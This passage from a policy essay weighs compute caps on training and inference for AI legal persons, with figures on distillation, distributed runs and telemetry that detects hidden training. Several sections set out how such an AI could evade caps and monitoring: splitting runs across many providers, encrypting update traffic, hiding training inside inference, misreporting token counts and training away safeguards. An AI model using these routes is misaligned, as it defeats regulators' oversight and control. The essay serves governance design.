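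Sellers can also look for customers who are distilling their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Sellers can evidently detect large-scale distillation, though in this case the customers had already collected a great deal. An AI that needed only 1,000 good examples would be much harder to spot.

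### Training spread over many sites

A developer can make a training run harder to detect by splitting it between sites. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps or more before the sites combine their changes, so ordinary internet connections are enough.

The largest runs of this kind are still small. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect finished in November 2024, had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. By the formula, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, described in a paper from March 2026, had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join without anyone's approval. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the most of any published internet run up to then. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but about a twentieth of the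 9 × 10^24 run. At the same rate of growth, internet runs would reach 9 × 10^24 FLOP in early 2028, but two runs are too few to establish a reliable trend.

Companies with their own fast networks have split much larger training runs across data centres. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Later models have probably used more, but developers rarely disclose where a run took place.

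The thresholds in force count all the compute used to build a model, wherever the chips are, so splitting a run across sites doesn't reduce the total that counts. A rule that applied to each data centre separately would be easier to avoid. A Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress, available on govinfo, defined a covered data centre as "physically co-located machines" with a capacity of 10^20 operations, which is roughly 100,000 H100s if that means operations per second. Two sites in different cities with 60,000 H100s each would both have fallen below that threshold.

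Noticing the run is harder. If an AI spread the 9 × 10^24 FLOP run over 20 providers for a year, each would supply fewer than 40 H100s, about as many as a small company might rent. The shared register needed for a usage cap would also help detect this. Monitoring network traffic would help too, since the sites would still have to exchange model updates regularly, but an AI could encrypt the traffic and send it through other services.

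### Where to set the limit

A limit for AI legal persons could be far lower than the thresholds in force, which lawmakers set high to spare smaller developers. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP may reach about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by early 2030, according to a projection cited on the legal site JD Supra. That growth is a reason to raise the threshold in a general law, but it has little bearing on what an AI should be free to train for itself. The table gives the cost of reaching each limit on H100s rented at October's index price and running at 40% of full speed.

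| Limit | Rental cost | Examples that would stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $190 million | Gemini Ultra |
| 10^25 | $19 million | The 9 × 10^24 run, DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10^24 | $1.9 million | Covenant-72B |
| 10^23 | $190,000 | INTELLECT-1 |

A limit of 10^24 operations for new models would probably keep an AI from training a frontier-class successor from scratch for now. It would have to be combined with the licence for changing existing models, because fine-tuning and distillation can produce a capable model with far less compute. The two rules would still let an AI train small tools, such as a program that sorts its messages.

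The licence would heavily burden an AI that learned from experience by regularly updating its own weights. The regulator could approve a programme of updates in advance and test the AI every few months, rather than approving each update. But a series of individually harmless updates might change the AI's goals as well as its skills, and current tests might not detect the change.

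## Does running models need a limit of its own?

Running models probably needs its own limit, because a limit on training alone would let an AI legal person run as many copies of itself as it could afford and let each copy think for as long as it liked. A cap on the chips it uses would restrict both, but it would restrict honest work as much as dangerous work. The AI could also get around the cap by buying answers from another company's model, so the law would have to limit those purchases too.

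An AI barred from training models can still grow by running more copies of itself. Training is a large effort that ends when the model is finished, while inference continues for as long as the model is in use. The compute available for inference determines how many copies can run at once and how long each can think.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute for inference in 2024, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research, according to Epoch AI, so inference took about 31% of the total. In 2025, Epoch AI reports, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D.

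*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1:4 between training and inference. That could be consistent with an even split between R&D and inference, because R&D includes much more than training the models a company releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. If a company split its compute evenly between R&D and inference, and final training runs took a quarter of the R&D half, the ratio of training to inference would be 1:4.

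Some R&D compute also goes to running models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. An AI legal person that only worked for customers would use all its compute for inference, so a training limit wouldn't affect it.

### How many copies would a cap allow?

Take the cap of 12,000,000 TPP from the earlier example, which allows about 760 H100s with a combined top speed of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Suppose the AI runs a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token then takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If the chips average 10% of their top speed, they produce:

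7.5 × 10^17 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 375,000 tokens per second

That is enough to run 7,500 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 31,500 people with 40-hour weeks. At October's index price, the rent would be about 28 cents an hour per copy.

The 10% is much lower than the 40% assumed for training because a chip generating text spends most of its time fetching data. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that the speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read the model's weights, and its stored data on the text so far, from memory. The calculation leaves out the work of reading long documents, and including it would reduce the number of copies.

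The result depends heavily on the size of the model. If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, the same chips could run only 750 copies. The number also falls in proportion if each copy writes faster, and rises if the chips waste less time.

About ten copies per H100 is probably too many for a frontier model. At that rate, the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 could have run 150 million copies. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates capacity from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports the result as 33–171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models, on chips shipped through 2027. Those chips should have several times the capacity of the January 2026 stock, so each H100-equivalent must support far fewer than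 ten agents. With cheaper models, the number of agents could be in the billions.

A cap on chips would also allow more copies each year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing speed, so capacity per unit of speed grew about 1.8-fold. If the AI's own chips improved at that rate, a fixed cap that allowed 7,500 copies this year would allow about 13,000 next year.

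### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford thinks that growing reliance on inference could break rules based on training compute. A model can often give better answers if it reasons at greater length or tries a problem many times. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more training. This leads to a rule of thumb, in which each tenfold increase counts as one step:

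effective steps = steps of training + 0.7 × steps of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, well below the thresholds in European and American law, and then uses 10,000 times the normal compute for each answer. That improves performance about as much as training with 630 times more compute, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, but the law would still treat it as a small model.

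The extra thinking needn't cost much. If a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens, an answer with the extra thinking takes 10 million, which would cost about $15 on the example's chips. An AI could afford that for the few problems that mattered most to it, though not for every email.

Ord acknowledges that many methods stop helping after a certain amount of extra thinking, and that getting past this point takes research. But developers were making quick progress. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

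Legislators can't easily fix the thresholds by adding inference compute to the total. A training threshold identifies a dangerous model, but whether a model crossed a combined threshold would depend on how somebody used it, so the same model could be above it one day and below it the next. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that have had the extra training needed to benefit from long reasoning. But that training can take very little compute. The 26-minute fine-tuning run on Alibaba's model, for example, used 1,000 worked solutions to improve its reasoning. A threshold that depended on such training would have to cover anyone who did a little of it.

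Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and British practice all leave out inference. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, list long inference as one of four ways to build a powerful model below a threshold. Sara Hooker goes further, rejecting the assumption that training compute has a stable relationship with risk. Erben and colleagues defend the EU's threshold, but their proposals for measuring it cover only training, and they regard enforcement on inference as an open problem.

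The best reply to Ord is that training has kept growing. When he wrote, employees at the leading laboratories were reporting that bigger training runs brought only modest gains. GPT-5 fitted this pattern, since it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI attributed that to commercial pressure to release it quickly and expected the next flagship model to need more. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has still risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP therefore still cover the largest models, but they can miss a smaller model that uses a lot of compute on each answer.

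For AI legal persons, Ord's argument is a reason to limit hardware. If a model needs a lot of inference to be dangerous, downloading its weights achieves little without the chips to run it. An AI that thinks 100 times longer about each task can do only 1% as many tasks with the same chips.

A cap would still let an AI use all its permitted compute on one problem. The 760 H100s in the example produce 32 billion tokens a day, about 32 million times as many as a normal answer takes. The AI would almost certainly run out of useful thinking to do on that problem long before it ran out of tokens. So the cap would limit how many hard problems the AI could work on, but it wouldn't stop the AI from solving any particular one.

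### When running a model is part of training it

Training involves a lot of inference, which makes it harder for the law to treat the two separately. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts practice problems by running inference, just as it does when it answers a customer.

The attempts often take up most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured their share at 49% of each training step, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *SortedRL* reports 70% of the computing resources for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) found 81% for one Cantonese model and 87% for another. In an extreme case, from *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), generating and judging answers took about 385 of the 413 seconds in a typical step, and updating the model took about 10.

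An AI could therefore do most of the computation in a training run on chips it rented for inference, and use other chips briefly for the updates. A law that counted only the updates would miss most of the compute, but one that counted every token a model might later learn from would treat much of the AI's ordinary work as training.

Ord describes a more ambitious version of this. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started with a model that suggested moves at random. For each move, a search program ran the model thousands of times to look ahead, and the two together played better than the model alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the search program's moves, put the improved model back into the search program, and repeated the process.

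Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the model played at about the level of a human professional without any search. Ord thinks language models might improve themselves in a similar way, by reasoning at length and then learning to reach the same answers directly. But he stresses that it is unclear whether this would work. The gains might soon run out, or they might be limited to mathematics and coding.

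A cap on all of an AI's chips would cover both stages of this process, so no one would have to tell them apart. It would slow self-improvement by limiting how many attempts the AI could generate. But a cap high enough to allow 7,500 working copies would also leave plenty of compute for self-improvement, so a legislature that wanted to prevent self-improvement would still need to know how the AI was using its chips.

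### Can a provider tell the difference?

A cloud provider can often tell training from inference without reading a customer's code or data. If billing records show that a customer is renting thousands of closely connected chips, the customer may well be training a large model. Network traffic is another clue, because chips training a model together exchange updates in a regular pattern, whereas a model serving users exchanges a lot of data with outside computers.

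Reinforcement learning might leave a distinctive pattern in network traffic. *Beat the long tail* (2025) points out that all the model's attempts have to finish before the next update, and that the weights keep changing. A customer training this way on separate groups of chips would have to send out new weights every few minutes, which a customer running a finished model has no reason to do. The provider could notice the size and timing of these transfers even if the customer encrypted them.

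Three studies from 2026 measured how well simple physical readings work.

| Study | What it measured | Result without disguise | Result with the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Routine readings from nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
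| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a whole data centre | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day |

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training from readings such as power, temperature and memory use, which Nvidia's chips already report once a second. They collected these readings from 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing. Training stands out partly because it takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference. When training used several chips at once, their detector caught at least 99.6% of runs, even disguised ones. The low figures in the table come from single chips and from customers who knew how the detector worked.

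Even a good detector would make many mistakes if a provider used it on every customer. This one wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training, so among 1,000 AI customers that were only running models, it would flag about 30. A provider could watch the flagged customers for longer or ask them for an explanation, but it shouldn't switch them off on this evidence alone.

A tenant normally can't change the readings a provider sees, but a data-centre owner could send false ones to a regulator. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work for five seconds at a time. Updating the weights causes a brief drop in power that doesn't occur during inference. Their attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28–69%,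 but they tested only one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the same kind of signal in the power supply of a whole building. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive at random. The best way they found to disguise training would require about two to four times as much compute for the same result.

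These figures come from simulated data. Other equipment with a regular cycle could trigger a false alarm. The simulation also gave 90% of the AI workload's peak power to one job. In a cloud data centre with hundreds of tenants, a meter on the building would probably reveal very little about an AI that rented a few dozen chips.

In both chip studies, training was hardest to detect when the customer mixed a little of it with a lot of inference. Much reinforcement learning has this mix even when the customer isn't trying to hide anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. Detection will probably work best for large runs that train a model from scratch, and worst for an AI that keeps making small changes to itself.

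Customer confidentiality limits what providers can learn, even from a perfect detector. A provider could learn that an AI was training a model, but not whether the model was a successor or a spam filter. It also couldn't tell whether 7,500 copies were answering customers' questions or planning a crime. To find out, it would have to look at the weights, data or text, which cloud contracts generally don't allow without a legal or technical reason.

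### What would an inference cap limit?

A cap on running models would limit how much an AI could do at once. That would matter most if the danger came from an AI doing many things simultaneously, such as trying to run thousands of companies or attack thousands of computer systems on the same day. A cap would also give humans more time to respond, because an AI with 7,500 copies couldn't suddenly deploy a million.

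Some kinds of influence need very little compute, though. The AI in the example could write about 160 million short messages a day, at 200 tokens each. A cap would have to be hundreds of times lower to prevent mass persuasion, and limits on sending messages would be more useful.

A single attack can also be cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test for about $1,000 each. Renting the example's cluster for half an hour costs about the same. An inference cap would therefore do little to stop an AI from carrying out one serious attack, though it might limit how many attacks the AI could attempt.

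The cap would also limit honest work. If each copy earned $1 an hour, the 7,500 copies would bring in about $66 million a year, or $47 million after rent. The AI couldn't earn more by adding copies, so it would have to find better-paid work or more efficient software. It might also hire people for jobs that would otherwise occupy its rented chips. Salib and Goldstein hope this kind of trade will keep AIs peaceful, but a very low cap would leave the AI with little to sell and less reason to cooperate.

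If AIs have interests, a cap has another drawback, because it could force some copies to stop. Nobody knows whether stopping one of 7,500 nearly identical copies would harm anyone. The answer might depend on whether the copy had its own memories and projects, and whether somebody saved them so it could resume later. A legislature could reduce this risk by guaranteeing every AI legal person enough compute to keep one copy running, but it would need a safeguard against AIs creating new legal persons just to collect the guarantee.

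### Buying answers by the token

A cap on chips would not count the computing behind answers that an AI bought from another company's model. Suppose the AI had reached its limit of 760 H100s and spent another $18 million a year on answers from a frontier model. At $10 per million tokens, it would get 1.8 trillion tokens, enough to keep about 1,100 streams of work running all year. If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, generating those answers would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.5 times what the AI's own chips would do in a year of inference.

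The answers an AI buys from another model might also be better than its own. An AI with modest abilities could decide what to ask and leave the difficult thinking to the other model.

Checking these customers would be harder than checking those who rent large clusters. Ansari points out that a seller of model output receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software, whereas identity checks for training usually involve a few big customers. Monitoring every request would also intrude much more on privacy than monitoring training runs.

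In one respect, however, bought output is easier to control than rented chips. The seller receives every request, so it can refuse dangerous ones. A company that rents out chips normally can't see the requests, and an AI running its own model could train away any safeguards the model had. Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 methods for governing inference in his survey rely on technology already in commercial use. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the customer isn't too capable, so they might fail against a highly capable AI.

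Sellers also want the business, although they may not need it badly right now. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. While that lasts, a seller can easily replace a suspicious customer it turns away.

### Tokens, copies or chips?

A legislature could write an inference cap in at least three ways. The limits in the table are equivalent for the AI in the example.

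| | Cap on tokens | Cap on copies | Cap on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the example | 11.8 trillion a year | 7,500 at a time | 12,000,000 TPP at a time |
| Who could count | The seller of the output, but not a cloud landlord | Mainly the AI itself | The cloud provider |
| Bought output | Covered | Unclear | Missed |
| How an AI could do more within the limit | Use a bigger model | Make each copy faster or more capable | Use more efficient software |

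A cap on copies seems to address the worry about numbers most directly, but it would be the hardest limit to enforce. In the example, a copy is one stream of work. The model's weights take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on three or four H100s, and one set of weights can serve dozens of streams at once. A provider would see the chips but couldn't tell whether they were running one conversation or 40. The AI could also get around the cap by merging ten copies into one that did ten times as much work on ten different tasks.

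A company that sells tokens can easily count them, because it usually bills by the token. On rented chips, only the AI's own software would count them, and a dishonest AI could report a false number. Tokens also differ in value. One from a trillion-parameter model takes ten times as much calculation as one from a 100-billion-parameter model, and is usually more useful.

A cap on chips works well where a token cap doesn't, because the cloud provider can check it without seeing what the AI is doing. The most practical arrangement is probably to cap the chips an AI rents and give it a separate allowance for the output it buys. The seller could multiply the number of tokens by the computation each one takes, so answers from a large model would use up the allowance faster. Companies often keep the size of their models secret, but they could report this total to a regulator without revealing it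 to their competitors.
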